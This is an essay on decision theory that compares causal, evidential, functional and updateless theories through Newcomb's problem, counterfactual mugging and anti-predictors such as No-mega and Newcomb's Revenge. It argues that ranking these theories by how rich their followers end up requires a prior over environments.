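# Anti-predictors and the need for a prior over environments in decision theory

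## Predictors, test cases and the theories they compare

Decision theory is the study of how an agent ought to choose, given what the agent believes and wants. Philosophers disagree about the right rule, and since 1969 they have based much of their argument on thought experiments in which a predictor, usually called Omega, forecasts the agent's choice and sets the payoffs according to the forecast. The forecasts are usually very accurate. Typically, agents who follow one theory end up rich while agents who follow a rival theory end up poor, and supporters of the first theory count this in its favour. The anti-predictor objection to this inference is that, for any way of deciding, one can imagine some other being who punishes agents for using it. The objectors argue that nobody can rank theories by a single case without first settling how much weight each imaginable being deserves.

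The main theories in the dispute are causal, evidential, functional and updateless decision theory (CDT, EDT, FDT and UDT). All four are rules for maximising expected utility. An outcome's utility is a number that measures how much the agent values it. In the cases below, each dollar adds one unit of utility, however rich the agent already is. An act's expected utility is the average utility of its possible outcomes, weighted by each outcome's probability if the agent performs the act.

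The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causal Decision Theory* describes a student who reasons that he will either pass his exam or fail it, that studying is wasted effort in both cases, and that he therefore shouldn't study. He overlooks that studying raises his chance of passing. The probabilities of outcomes must therefore be allowed to vary with the act. The theories differ over which connections between an act and the rest of the world should make them vary.

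### Newcomb's problem

Robert Nozick's *Newcomb's Problem and Two Principles of Choice* (1969) introduced a puzzle devised by the physicist William Newcomb. An agent faces two boxes, a transparent one that holds $1,000 and an opaque one that holds either $1,000,000 or nothing. She may take only the opaque box ("one-boxing") or both boxes ("two-boxing"). A reliable predictor has already put the million in the opaque box if it predicted that she would one-box, and left the box empty if it predicted that she would two-box. Nothing she does now can change the contents.

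| | Predictor expected one box | Predictor expected two boxes |
|---|---|---|
| She takes one box | $1,000,000 | $0 |
| She takes both boxes | $1,001,000 | $1,000 |

In either column, taking both boxes pays $1,000 more than taking one. But the predictor is rarely wrong, so nearly everyone ends up in the top left or bottom right cell.

An agent who follows CDT considers only what her act would cause and holds fixed everything it cannot influence, including the contents of the opaque box. If p is her probability that this box is full, one-boxing is worth 1,000,000p and two-boxing is worth 1,000,000p + 1,000, which is more for any p. She therefore takes both boxes and usually gets only $1,000, because the predictor foresaw her choice and left the opaque box empty.

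An agent who follows EDT weights outcomes by their probability conditional on the act, so in effect she chooses the act that would be the best news about herself. *Functional Decision Theory* (Yudkowsky and Soares, 2017) uses a predictor who is right 99% of the time. One-boxing then has an expected utility of 0.99 × 1,000,000 = 990,000, against 0.01 × 1,001,000 + 0.99 × 1,000 = 11,000 for two-boxing. She therefore takes one box and usually receives the million.

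FDT is Yudkowsky and Soares's own proposal. An agent who follows it treats her decision as the output of a fixed mathematical function and asks which output would have the best results. The predictor forecasts well because it has an accurate model of the same function, much as two working calculators give the same answer to the same sum. So when she imagines the function returning "two boxes", she also imagines the predictor's model returning it, and the opaque box probably being empty. Her expected payoffs are again 990,000 for one box and 11,000 for two, so she takes one box.

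EDT and FDT recommend different actions when an action is correlated with an outcome but the correlation does not come from a model of the agent. In the smoking lesion problem, a lesion causes both a love of smoking and a fatal cancer, while smoking itself does no harm. The agent values smoking at $1,000 and freedom from cancer at $1,000,000. On the standard reading of EDT, she abstains because smoking would be evidence that she has the lesion. Followers of CDT and FDT smoke because the lesion is not based on a prediction of anyone's decision, so abstaining would not reduce the risk of cancer.

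Newcomb's problem doesn't require a nearly infallible predictor. *Can CDT rationalise the ex ante optimal policy via modified anthropics?* (2024) works through a version with 75% accuracy, in which one-boxers average $750,000 and two-boxers $251,000. With the same prizes, one-boxers average more than two-boxers whenever the predictor's accuracy is above 50.05%.

### Counterfactual mugging

Forty years after Nozick, Vladimir Nesov's *Counterfactual Mugging* (2009), posted on LessWrong, an online forum about rationality, presented a harder case. Omega tells the agent that it has tossed a fair coin and that, because the coin came up tails, it wants $100 from her. If the coin had come up heads, Omega would have given her $10,000, provided it predicted that she would pay the $100 on tails. Omega is honest and can work out what she would have done in a situation that never arose.

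Before the toss, being someone who pays is worth

0.5 × 10,000 − 0.5 × 100 = 4,950

and being someone who refuses is worth 0. After tails, paying is worth −100 and refusing is worth 0. The agent learns of the game only at this later point.

Nesov rules out two obvious reasons to pay. The agent will never meet Omega again, so she cannot pay in the hope of a better toss next time. She also cannot appeal to the supposed parallel worlds of quantum mechanics, because the coin is stipulated to land tails in practically all of them. An agent who pays loses $100, and all she gets in return is that she would have been rich if the coin had landed heads. Followers of CDT refuse to pay, and in this case so do followers of EDT, because once an agent knows that the coin landed tails, paying is evidence only that she is $100 poorer.

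The idea is a little older than its name. A comment under Nesov's post points to a 2007 report by the philosopher Kenny Easwaran on the ideas of Josh von Korff, then a physics graduate student at Berkeley. Von Korff imagined a traveller in ancient Greece who meets either a beggar or a god each day. She can give the beggar a penny. The god gives her a gold coin only if she would have given a penny to a beggar that day. Easwaran thought it very odd to give up a penny in the actual world so that a counterpart elsewhere might receive gold. Von Korff answered that if people could get food only in this way, everyone would see generous people doing well, and generosity would spread. That is a fair answer, but it assumes a world where such gods are common.

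*Embedded Agency* (Demski and Garrabrant, 2019) gives a version without a superhuman being. Alice draws a card, high or low with equal chance, and may show it to Bob. Bob then states his probability p that the card is high, and Alice loses p² dollars. Bob has an incentive to be honest and understands perfectly how Alice thinks. If Alice shows a low card, p is 0 and she loses nothing. But if she always shows low cards, Bob will know that a card she hides is high, and she will lose a dollar whenever she draws a high one, for an average loss of 50 cents. If she never shows her card, Bob can only say one half, and she loses 25 cents every time. When she hides a low card, she therefore accepts a small certain loss to avoid a larger one she would have suffered had the card been high, which is why Demski and Garrabrant treat the game as equivalent to Nesov's case.

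### Policies, commitments and the prior

In all these games, an agent's payoff depends partly on her dispositions, meaning what she would do in a situation, whether or not it arises. A policy specifies what she does in every situation she might meet; formally, it maps each possible observation to an action. Only two policies matter in counterfactual mugging, "pay on tails" and "refuse on tails". When the coin lands heads, what Omega pays her depends on her policy, although she does nothing.

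An agent who hears of such a game early enough can precommit by doing something now that forces her later choice or penalizes the alternative. Nesov's example is a contract with a third party under which she forfeits $1,000 if she ever refuses to give Omega the $100. Even a follower of CDT who has signed that contract pays when asked. The philosopher Wolfgang Schwarz calls it uncontroversial that someone who can bind herself to one-boxing before the prediction should do so; her future self then carries out the plan without deciding anything.

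Whether CDT and EDT agents will commit to paying depends on when they are asked. LessWrong's *Updateless Decision Theory* describes Omega as scanning the agent at some moment and consulting the scan later. A CDT agent will commit before the scan, because her commitment then causally affects what the scan contains. She will decline the same commitment after the scan, even if she has not yet seen the coin. An EDT agent will usually still accept after the scan, because she takes her choice as evidence about what it contains, and will refuse only once she has seen tails. Both agents end up abandoning a plan they would have endorsed earlier. In Nesov's case, neither can commit beforehand, because Omega explains the game only after the coin toss.

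UDT is an attempt to do without the contract. Wei Dai first set it out in *Towards a New Decision Theory* (2009). As Demski and Garrabrant summarise it, the agent does whatever her earlier self would have committed to do. A more exact statement uses the agent's prior, which is the set of probabilities she assigns to the possibilities before she observes anything. Ordinarily, an agent who makes an observation updates. She discards the possibilities it rules out, rescales the probabilities of the rest, and picks the act that looks best by the new probabilities. An agent who follows UDT picks the policy with the highest expected utility by the prior, then does whatever that policy prescribes for the observation she has made. A policy can prescribe different acts for different observations, so she still responds to what she sees, but the possibilities she now knows to be unrealised keep their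 weight when she compares policies.

Dai writes counterfactual mugging as a short computer program in which the agent starts with $100. His coin is reversed, so heads is the losing side. Averaged over both sides of the coin, the payer finishes with $5,050 and the refuser with $100, so the gap is again $4,950. Dai also leaves the agent to judge how accurate Omega's predictions are. With a fair coin, being a payer only has to raise the chance that Omega predicts payment by more than one percentage point for paying to have the higher expected payoff.

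Dai's original version of UDT scored one act at a time. Later versions score whole policies because scoring single acts can lead to a worse result, as in a case described in LessWrong's article. Someone tosses a coin, shows it to the agent, and lets her choose between $10 and $20. He also simulates what she would have chosen had the coin landed the other way, and she gets nothing if the two choices differ. An agent who evaluates "take $20 on heads" alone may expect her other self to take $10, and so take $10 as well. If she compares complete policies, she finds that "take $20 either way" earns the most. Yudkowsky and Soares say that their preferred formulation of FDT also selects policies, and an agent who follows it pays Omega for the same reason that a follower of UDT does.

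The case for judging policies from before the observation is that Omega's payment on heads depends on what the agent would do on tails. If she stops considering heads once she has seen tails, she ignores most of what her policy affects. *Reframing LessWrong-style decision theory as commitment*, a later essay on the same theories, accepts the recommendation to pay but offers another reading, in which paying is a kind of loyalty to one's past self and falls outside decision theory proper. Both readings require an account of what the past self believed.

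The value of paying depends heavily on those beliefs. If the prior gives heads a probability h, paying is worth 10,000h − 100(1 − h), which is positive only when h is above roughly 1%. At h = 0.5 the result is Nesov's 4,950. Updating on tails sets h to 0, and the result is then −100. In this sense, the disagreement over whether to pay is about which h to use. But h covers only uncertainty about the coin. Using the formula also means assuming that the agent's prior contains Omega, its coin, and no other being with an interest in how she treats Omega. Demski and Garrabrant remark that UDT makes sense only if the earlier self can foresee every possible situation. A prior over all possibilities would meet that requirement, but a realistic agent may be unable to supply one.

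### Wealth as evidence

The usual way to argue from such cases is to fix the problem, work out what a follower of each theory would do, and compare how much each gets. Yudkowsky and Soares measure a theory by the average utility its followers would expect to get if they faced the dilemma repeatedly. They call this the argument from utility and base most of their case for FDT on it. They say it would be strange if the correct theory of rationality were one whose textbooks you would hide from people you love, for fear that they would adopt it and do worse. In Yudkowsky's earlier post *Newcomb's Problem and Regret of Rationality*, the one-boxer makes the same argument by taunting the two-boxer for being so rational and yet not rich. The two-boxer replies that Omega chooses to reward irrational dispositions.

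In *Toward Idealized Decision Theory*, Soares and Fallenstein (2015) use the method against both CDT and EDT, describing cases in which each theory's followers lose money they could have kept. In one case, a blackmailer can predict what an artificial trading agent will do, and he releases a virus only if he is confident that the agent will pay $100 million to avert a loss of $150 million. A CDT agent would pay once the virus was out, so the blackmailer releases it. In another, a researcher uses a carefully timed message to get $100 million out of an EDT agent that wants to avoid bad news about a scandal it cannot affect.

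In Newcomb's problem, the comparison is easy because nearly every one-boxer is richer than nearly every two-boxer. It is harder in counterfactual mugging. Among the people whom Omega asks for money, all who pay are $100 worse off than all who refuse, and the payers do better only if we also count the tosses that came up heads. LessWrong's article on the case distinguishes problems where an updateless agent gains in her own situation from problems where other possible versions of her gain. So "ends up poorer" has no fixed meaning until someone specifies which situations go into the average and with what weights. Nesov himself left open whether handing over the $100 is an example of winning.

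The same difficulty arises in choosing which predictors to include. According to LessWrong's article, Yudkowsky has argued that most people agree to pay once the story makes Omega a regular part of the environment that often puts such questions to people. Their judgment about the right act thus seems to depend on what they think the world contains, as von Korff's did. A commenter on Nesov's post soon proposed No-mega, who gives $10,000 to exactly those people who would have refused Omega. *Solving Newcomb's problem with (possibly non) expected utility theory* (2016), a post on the blog Crooked Timber, rejects cultivating a one-boxing disposition on the ground that a being who rewards greed is just as likely to turn up as Newcomb's predictor. These cases leave open how much it counts against a theory that its followers lose money to one imagined being.

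## What an anti-predictor is and what the argument from it claims

An anti-predictor is a predictor that punishes behaviour a given test case rewards, or rewards behaviour the test case punishes. Whether a predictor is an anti-predictor therefore depends on the test case. For example, Omega pays people who would hand over $100 if a coin landed tails. A being that pays people who would refuse is an anti-predictor for Omega's game, and Omega is also an anti-predictor for that being's game.

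### No-mega and the numbered box

In *The counterfactual anti-mugging*, a 2009 comment on Nesov's *Counterfactual Mugging*, Caspian specified No-mega's rule. No-mega, which is as trustworthy as Omega, explains Omega's game to the agent and works out what she would have done if Omega had asked her for $100 and she had never met No-mega. It gives her $10,000 only if she would have refused. No-mega asks her nothing and offers her no choice, so she cannot affect the outcome once they meet.

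Yudkowsky replied that he would get the money only if No-mega asked what he would do knowing about No-mega. Someone who has never heard of such a being has no reason to prepare for it. Caspian's second scenario removes that difficulty. The agent has a magic box labelled with a number p. When she opens it, No-mega comes out with probability p. Otherwise Omega comes out, tosses a fair coin and plays the usual game. She knows all this beforehand and may precommit before opening the box.

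If she is someone who pays Omega, she gets nothing from No-mega and an average of $4,950 from Omega. If she refuses, she gets $10,000 from No-mega and nothing from Omega. Paying is therefore the better policy when

4,950(1 − p) > 10,000p

which holds when p is below 4,950/14,950, or 99/299, about 0.331. A reader of the thread who did the same sum got 9/29, about 0.310, because he used stakes of 10 to 1 where Nesov has 100 to 1. He concluded that the usual explanations of why a follower of UDT pays Omega were incomplete and misleading.

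The threshold is well below one half mainly because Omega's prize depends on a coin and No-mega's does not. If No-mega also tossed a coin and paid refusers only on heads, the threshold would rise to 99/199, or about 0.497. It would still be slightly below one half because payers lose $100 when Omega's coin lands tails. If No-mega instead offers a guaranteed prize of P dollars, the threshold is 4,950/(4,950 + P), so with a prize of $1 million, refusing is the better policy once p exceeds about half a percent.

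Outside the thought experiment there is no box, and most people expect to meet neither Omega nor No-mega. If the chance that either exists is one in a trillion, the expected gain from each policy shrinks by the same factor, and the comparison still depends on how likely No-mega is relative to Omega. When a reader asked what the point was, Caspian answered that a superintelligence could just as easily reward one kind of person as the other, and that the rational precommitment depends on which kind of being one expects to meet. Caspian expected to meet neither, but could not rule out fallible human versions of either, and declined to precommit.

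No-mega also withholds the money from people who never committed to paying Omega but would have paid when asked. It responds to the disposition to pay, which an agent can have without ever having thought about the matter. This was the reply to another commenter, who had suggested that No-mega makes what one should do on meeting Omega different from what one should commit to now, since an early commitment to pay risks losing No-mega's money.

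A LessWrong post of November 2020 used No-mega in an argument about what UDT recommends. The writer accepted updateless reasoning but could not see how giving away $100 for nothing counted as winning, and he looked for a way to keep the money without abandoning UDT. He assumed that, before the agent learns anything, No-mega is as likely as Omega.

| Situation | Probability | Would pay Omega | Would refuse Omega |
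|---|---|---|---|
| Omega, heads | 0.25 | $10,000 | $0 |
| Omega, tails | 0.25 | −$100 | $0 |
| No-mega | 0.5 | $0 | $10,000 |
| Expected value | | $2,475 | $5,000 |

On these numbers, a follower of UDT should refuse. By the time she meets Omega, she has also learned that the coin landed tails, which under UDT she must ignore. Whether she may still disregard No-mega because she has met Omega depends on which state of knowledge her prior comes from, and readers of the post disagreed about this.

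The argument does not require Omega and No-mega to be equally likely. If No-mega were only half as likely as Omega, refusing would still have the higher expected payoff, $3,333 against $3,300 for paying. The writer admitted that Omega seemed more likely to him and that he could not formally say why. If he is wrong about the probabilities, his conclusion fails, but so does the usual claim that UDT recommends paying, unless someone defends the probabilities that claim assumes. The example undermines only the practice of inferring UDT's answer from Nesov's story alone. UDT itself is unaffected, because a follower who knew the right probabilities would pay or refuse accordingly and do as well on average as any policy allows.

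### Newcomb's Revenge

Many people who take one box in Newcomb's problem would refuse to pay Omega, so No-mega may not trouble them. A similar case targets one-boxing. Schwarz, in *Binding and pre-emptive binding in Newcomb's Problem* (2022), asks whether we should all become one-boxers now, even though we have no reason to expect a Newcomb problem. He attributes the proposal to the philosopher Wolfgang Spohn. The argument for it is that one-boxers do better in Newcomb problems and that the disposition makes no difference elsewhere.

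Schwarz argues that it does make a difference elsewhere. In the case he calls Newcomb's Revenge, the agent faces the same two boxes and options, but a demon has tried to find out what she would do in Newcomb's original problem. The demon left the opaque box empty if it concluded that she would take one box there, and put in a million if it concluded that she would take both.

An agent in Revenge has no reason to leave the $1,000 behind, because the demon's decision doesn't depend on what she takes there. One reader suggested that a follower of FDT could plan to take one box in Newcomb's problem and both boxes in Revenge. Schwarz agreed that everyone would take both boxes in Revenge, but pointed out that someone with this plan gets $1,000 there. Someone who would take both boxes in either problem gets $1,001,000.

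| Disposition in Newcomb's problem | Newcomb's problem | Newcomb's Revenge |
|---|---|---|
| Take one box | $1,000,000 | $1,000 |
| Take both boxes | $1,000 | $1,001,000 |

Let r be Revenge's share of the joint weight of the two problems, and suppose the predictions are always right. The one-boxing disposition is then worth 1,000,000(1 − r) + 1,000r, and the two-boxing disposition 1,000(1 − r) + 1,001,000r. One-boxing is worth more only if r is below 999/1999, or about 49.97%. The predictors' accuracy hardly affects this threshold. If they are right 99% of the time in both problems, it is 979/1959, less than a thousandth of a percentage point lower.

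A LessWrong user proposed the same case, under the name "Inverse Newcomb's Problem", in *Functional Decision Theory vs Causal Decision Theory*, and added up what each agent earns by going through both problems once. The follower of CDT gets $1,002,000 and the follower of FDT gets $1,001,000, which the user counted as a win for CDT. Each agent gets the million in one of the two problems, so CDT's lead is just the $1,000 that the one-boxer gives up in Newcomb's problem. A small shift in the weights reverses the result. If Newcomb's problem has a weight of 50.1% and Revenge 49.9%, the follower of FDT is ahead.

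The argument therefore depends on the two problems being equally likely. The user defends this assumption by saying that the predictor's motives determine which problem the agent faces, and that nobody can justify thinking one motive more likely than the other. Schwarz, more carefully, asks, "Who knows which you are more likely to face?", and concludes that we can't say which disposition does better without more information about the world. Not knowing which problem is more likely is different from knowing that they are equally likely. So Schwarz's point is a reason not to conclude that FDT does better, but it isn't a reason to conclude that CDT does.

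The totals also depend on which problems are included. A commenter on the "inverse" post added one in which the predictor fills the opaque box only for people who would take one box in Newcomb's original problem, and everyone is again free to take both. One-boxers get $1,001,000 there and two-boxers get $1,000. Over all three problems, one-boxers collect $2,002,000 and two-boxers $1,003,000. Adding more problems of this kind can reverse the ranking any number of times.

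### What the being responds to

Anti-predictors differ in which fact about the agent decides her payoff, and the differences matter to how much an argument can do with them.

Some anti-predictors respond to the agent's choice in the problem she is facing. One commenter under Nesov's post imagined an Omega who says that it was going to kill the agent if she handed over the $100, but has worked out that she won't. In the analogous version of Newcomb's problem, the predictor fills the opaque box only if it expects the agent to take both boxes in this problem. If the agent knows the rule, she takes both boxes whether she follows CDT, EDT or FDT, and gets $1,001,000. An agent who takes one box out of blind habit does badly, but none of the three theories does, because each takes the new payoffs into account. So although the theories get different payoffs in the original problem, reversing the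 predictor's rule does not reverse their ranking.

No-mega and Schwarz's demon respond to the agent's choice in another problem. A LessWrong user gave a general recipe for such beings in *How can we compare decision theories?* (2010). If theories A and B differ, they must recommend different acts in some scenario. Omega simulates the agent in that scenario, then offers her a choice of two envelopes. The right-hand envelope always holds $1,000. The left-hand one holds $1,000,000 if the simulated agent did what B recommends, and is otherwise empty. A follower of B leaves with $1,000,000 and a follower of A with $1,000. Swapping A and B gives a case in which A's follower gets the million. If the scenario is Newcomb's problem, the first version amounts to Newcomb's Revenge with envelopes.

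One reader answered that A is not at fault, because its follower loses only through not knowing, in the simulated scenario, that her choice will decide a later payment. If she knew, she would take it into account. The LessWrong post *Why Prefer Any Decision Theory?* (2026) works this out for Newcomb's Revenge. If a follower of FDT knows that the demon is at work and that the "Newcomb's problem" she seems to face may be its simulation of her, she takes both boxes in the simulation as well and ends up with $1,001,000. She loses only if she believes the simulated problem is real. Whether that makes the case a deception, and whether a deception may count against a theory, are questions for the dispute about fairness.

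A third sort of being responds to the agent's decision procedure itself. The 2010 post gives the example of an envelope that contains $1 billion only if the person choosing does not use theory A to choose. Four years before Newcomb's Revenge, Schwarz, in *On Functional Decision Theory* (2018), imagined someone who gives followers of FDT a choice between bad and worse options and gives followers of CDT great ones. He writes that an engineer who wanted to build a successful agent for that environment would be wise not to build one that follows FDT. An agent who learns about No-mega can escape its penalty by becoming someone who would refuse Omega, but an agent punished for using FDT can escape only by giving up FDT, not by acting differently in any problem. Another agent who behaved in exactly the same way for some other reason would get the better options.

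The two kinds of being also need different information. A being that applies No-mega's rule must forecast behaviour, which people do every day with some success when they judge one another's character. A being that punishes a procedure must look at how the agent reaches her decisions, since two procedures can lead to the same acts. *Decision Theory Anti-realism*, another LessWrong post, considers demons who instead punish an agent because her programmers adopted a particular theory.

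### The argument in steps

People who cite No-mega or Newcomb's Revenge do not all draw the same conclusion from it. Listing the premises separately makes it easier to see what each person is committed to.

1. One theory is better than another only if its followers do better overall, across the environments they might face.
2. For any two theories that recommend different acts somewhere, there is a possible environment in which followers of the first do better and another in which followers of the second do better.
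3. If each theory does better in some environment, which does better overall depends on how much weight each environment gets.
4. The descriptions of the environments do not fix their weights.
5. Nothing else fixes the weights closely enough to settle the order.

The first premise judges a decision theory by how wealthy its followers become, which is the measure Yudkowsky and Soares use to argue for FDT. Someone who thinks that a rational choice can leave people poorer through no fault of their own will reject this premise, and doesn't need anti-predictors to resist that argument. Schwarz holds this view. He says it is insane to refuse a blackmailer who wants a single dollar when exposure would ruin you, as FDT recommends, and he would say so even if selfish agents in a world like ours did better by following FDT. He adopts the premise only to show that the case for FDT is incomplete even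 by its proponents' own measure.

The envelope recipe supports the second premise. It relies on beings that respond to choices in other problems or to the procedure itself, because reversing a rule about the present choice need not reverse the order of the theories. A principled reason to exclude both kinds of being would remove the support for the premise, which is why much of the later debate is about fairness.

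The third premise follows from arithmetic if overall success means a weighted average. Suppose followers of the first theory get g more than their rivals in one environment and l less in the other. If the first environment has weight w and the second 1 − w, the first theory is ahead when wg > (1 − w)l, or w > l/(g + l). If g and l are positive and finite, this threshold lies strictly between 0 and 1, so some weights favour each theory. The difference is 10,000 in No-mega and 4,950 in Omega, so the threshold is a weight of about 0.669 on Omega, which corresponds to the 0.331 on No-mega found above.

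The most modest conclusion is that success in one case is not decisive. This follows from premise 1 and a very small part of premise 2, because one counterexample is enough. If Newcomb's Revenge is possible and should be given some weight, then one-boxers' getting rich in Newcomb's problem does not establish that one-boxing is the better disposition overall. This answers the one-boxer who taunts two-boxers for being poor. Adding more cases of the same sort does not help her much, because the recipe produces a reversed version of each one.

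A stronger conclusion is that the two theories cannot be ranked until somebody supplies weights. This needs premises 1 to 4, and extending it to every pair of theories needs premise 2 in its general form. In the discussion of the 2010 post, a commenter compared the situation to an Omega who asks whether you prefer red or blue and pays a million if your favourite colour matches its own. The best answer depends on how likely you are to meet an Omega who prefers red. The commenter credited Caspian with having found the same problem in UDT earlier, and was not completely satisfied with the reply that one should just use priors. He wanted a theory that could work from a local description of the scenario, without assumptions about every other scenario that might exist.

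A defender of FDT can accept this conclusion, and the 2026 post does. Its writer says that when you run into a no-free-lunch theorem, a result that no method wins everywhere, "you need a prior", and then scores FDT and CDT by giving each problem a weight. Schwarz also says that which agents fare better depends on the environment. The two disagree about what the weights are, or whether anyone can say, and more anti-predictors will not settle that disagreement.

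The strongest conclusion, that there is no ranking to find, also requires premise 5. Disagreement about the weights alone is not enough. If reasonable people gave Revenge anywhere from 1% to 40% of the joint weight, one-boxing would still come out ahead at every figure in that range. The objector has to show that equally defensible weights fall on both sides of the threshold and that no further evidence or argument could exclude either group. Neither Caspian nor Schwarz tries to show this.

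*Decision Theory Anti-realism* concludes that there is no fact about which theory is better, but its argument is different because it also relies on the claim that "better" has several meanings. The post lists eight. One meaning imagines a miracle that overrides the agent's programming at the moment of choice. The prediction then no longer tracks what she does, so taking both boxes always pays more. Another compares actual agents who tend to choose as each theory recommends, and the one-boxers are richer. Others compare agents who consciously apply a theory, or programmers who build it into their machines. These comparisons also have different results when demons punish one group but not the other. The post compares the search for the true decision theory to an argument about the best programming language.

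This extra premise does not depend on anti-predictors, and fixing the weights would not remove the ambiguity. It does not make every comparison pointless, since the writer allows that the question has an answer once we have said precisely what we want from a theory. An engineer who has to choose a rule for a machine has already picked one of the eight meanings and lacks only the weights. A commenter objected that people before modern chemistry had several rival ways of thinking about materials, each useful for something, and might have wrongly concluded that none would ever turn out to be best.

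### Whether the argument proves too much

Many readers have felt that such scenarios are somehow illegitimate. In Caspian's thread, one proposed MetaOmega, who pays $10,000 only to people No-mega would not have paid, and O-mega, who kills your family unless you are an "Alphabetic Decision Theorist". He called the device cheating, but admitted that he had no formal way to tell legitimate decision problems from illegitimate ones. Under the 2010 post, another reader proposed a test that all but the most arbitrary theories fail, in which Omega pays $1 billion to anyone who happened to recite the 1st, 4th, 9th and 16th prime numbers, and so on up to the 100th, during some earlier scenario.

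A reply to the 2020 post turned this discomfort into an objection. If we can add a No-mega to counterfactual mugging, we can also add a being who pays $50,000 to those who do hand over the $100, or beings who reward defection or cooperation in the prisoner's dilemma. An agent who considers what she would do in other situations can then be led to any conclusion in any thought experiment. The reply concluded that, since thought experiments are evidently of some use in decision theory, it is reasonable to assume that no such beings are present.

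The objector can grant the assumption that No-mega is absent and ask what it is for. If the question is what UDT recommends to an agent who is certain that only Omega and its coin exist, the assumption is part of the question, and bringing in No-mega changes the subject. Thought experiments used this way are still useful for seeing where theories differ and why. But someone who says we should adopt UDT, or build machines that follow it, because its followers do better is assuming that No-mega is absent from the real world, and a stipulation can't support that assumption.

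Critics of Pascal's wager argue in much the same way. Pascal argued that the chance of an infinite reward makes it prudent to believe in God, and they reply that some other god might reward unbelief. They object that Pascal gives one possible god all the weight without saying why, and they need not believe in the other god to make this objection. The objection about Omega is similar, and it allows that there may be a good reason to favor Omega that nobody has yet stated.

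The remaining worry is that the same reasoning would undermine decisions nobody doubts. We can imagine a demon who ruins everyone who looks both ways before crossing the road, but we still look both ways. *Why Prefer Any Decision Theory?* gives the example of torture, which would be harmless if every other person were the puppet of a demon who enjoyed being tortured and only acted distressed. No one takes this as a reason to reconsider whether torture is wrong. The paper accuses FDT's critics of demanding a rigour from decision theory that they demand from nothing else.

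An objector can reply that the cases differ in evidence. We know a great deal about traffic and about people in pain, so we give the demon and the daemon almost no weight, but we have no comparable record of Newcomb's predictor or of the demon in Newcomb's Revenge. This seems right, but it limits the argument to cases where such evidence is missing. The 2026 post's main example after Newcomb's problem is a driver who will rescue a stranger from the desert only if he expects her to pay him later, and the post also mentions employers who hire only people they expect to work hard. Everyone has met people who reward those they expect to keep their word. If Newcomb's problem is a simplified version of such dealings, experience gives us evidence about how much weight it should get, and the objector would have to find people who regularly do the reverse.

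## The "why ain'cha rich?" dispute over rewarded irrationality

The anti-predictor argument relies on its targets' own premise that a better decision theory makes its followers richer. Philosophers were disputing that premise three decades before Caspian described No-mega. One-boxers, who nearly always leave Newcomb's problem richer, like to ask two-boxers, "If you're so smart, why ain'cha rich?"

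The standard reply comes from Gibbard and Harper (1978), in *Counterfactuals and Two Kinds of Expected Utility*. They conclude that when someone predicts behaviour well and pays handsomely for predicted irrationality, the irrational get rich and the rational do not. On this view, the two-boxer never turned down a million, because the opaque box was already empty when she chose and she took all the money available.

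Gibbard and Harper also used a version in which both boxes are transparent. Followers of both CDT and EDT take both boxes, whether or not they see $1 million in the first. The predictor foresees this, so they almost never see the million. Someone who takes only the first box whatever she sees will almost always find it full. She leaves behind $1,000 that she can see, but ends up far richer than followers of EDT. If ending up poorer shows that two-boxers are wrong in the original problem, it seems to show that followers of EDT are wrong in this one.

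Ahmed and Price (2011), in *Arntzenius on "Why ain'cha rich?"*, turned the taunt into an argument with four steps:

1. In Newcomb problems, one-boxing has a higher average return than two-boxing.
2. Everyone can see that this is so.
3. So one-boxing foreseeably does better than two-boxing.
4. So CDT commits its followers to the foreseeably worse option whenever they face Newcomb's problem.

Causalists, the supporters of CDT, accept the first two steps, and they accept the third if it means only that one-boxers as a group will predictably be richer. They object to the fourth, where "worse" has to mean worse for the person choosing, because she gets $1,000 more by taking both boxes whatever the opaque one contains. If step 4 only repeats the comparison of averages, causalists can accept it too and reject the inference from a lower average to an irrational choice. *Why Ain't Evidentialists Rich?*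 (Weatherson 2024) attacks this inference.

Wells, in *Equal Opportunity and Newcomb's Problem* (2019), points out that the taunt begs the question if it is stated in terms of expected returns. An option's expected return, calculated in the one-boxer's way, is its expected utility according to EDT, so anyone who says that rational people maximise it has assumed EDT. He thinks the taunt works better as an inference to the best explanation. One-boxers are richer, and the proposed explanation is that they choose rationally and two-boxers don't.

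### Lewis's proof

In *Why Ain'cha Rich?* (1981), Lewis asked whether one-boxers and two-boxers could both accept Gibbard and Harper's moral. As a two-boxer, he would have liked them to. It seems that a good enough predictor could make irrational people rich whatever rationality turns out to be, and one-boxers who conceded this could hardly keep citing their own wealth as evidence that one-boxing is rational. Lewis concluded that they can consistently refuse to concede it.

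He imagines that the predictor, who until now has left a million for people who choose irrationally by the standard of CDT, starts leaving it instead for people who choose irrationally by the standard of EDT, whichever choice that is. If neither choice is irrational, the predictor will never leave a million. The predictor announces all this, and the agent is convinced, or nearly convinced, that he has predicted her correctly.

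Let m₁ be an agent's probability that the million is there if she takes one box, and m₂ her probability that it is there if she takes both. If she follows EDT, taking one box is worth 1,000,000m₁ to her and taking both is worth 1,000,000m₂ + 1,000, so one-boxing is better exactly when m₁ is greater than m₂ + 0.001.

| The agent's beliefs | Choice that EDT counts as irrational | What the announced policy implies | Contradiction |
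|---|---|---|---|
| m₁ < m₂ + 0.001 | One box | m₁ is near 1, m₂ near 0 | 1 is not less than 0.001 |
| m₁ = m₂ + 0.001 | Neither | m₁ and m₂ are both 0 | 0 does not equal 0.001 |
| m₁ > m₂ + 0.001 | Both boxes | m₁ is near 0, m₂ near 1 | 0 is not greater than 1.001 |

The problem is impossible because no set of beliefs fits the story. When the predictor convincingly promises a million for a choice, that choice becomes good news, and EDT tells people to choose what would be the best news. The proof works even if the agent thinks the predictor is only slightly more accurate than chance. If the agent thinks the predictor is right with probability a, the first case requires a < (1 − a) + 0.001. This fails once a reaches 50.05%, the same threshold above which one-boxing has the higher expected payoff in the original problem.

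Lewis reports an objection, raised in discussion, about an agent who is certain that she will do whatever EDT recommends. She reasons that the predictor has therefore left her no million, that she may as well have the $1,000, and that taking both boxes is rational. This is the first case in the table, except that she gives one-boxing probability zero. Probabilities conditional on a zero-probability event are undefined, so m₁ has no value and the contradiction never arises. One-boxers would then have to admit that a predictor can openly reward choices that are irrational by their own standard.

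Lewis answers that nobody who is still deliberating is already certain what she will do. If she is certain, the distinction between rational and irrational acts is undefined for her, since EDT compares acts by what each would indicate. If she is uncertain, she must lack some knowledge about herself, most plausibly about which standard of rationality she will follow, so she can't be sure of doing what EDT recommends. The objection requires complete certainty, because if an agent gives one-boxing even a one-in-a-million chance, m₁ is definite and the contradiction arises again.

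The result depends more on how EDT is defined than on anything about money. EDT selects the act with the highest expected payoff given that act, so nobody can convince an EDT follower, while she is choosing, that the other act has a higher expected payoff. Lewis calls the outcome a standoff, in which two-boxers can consistently say that "the riches were reserved for the irrational" and one-boxers can consistently deny it.

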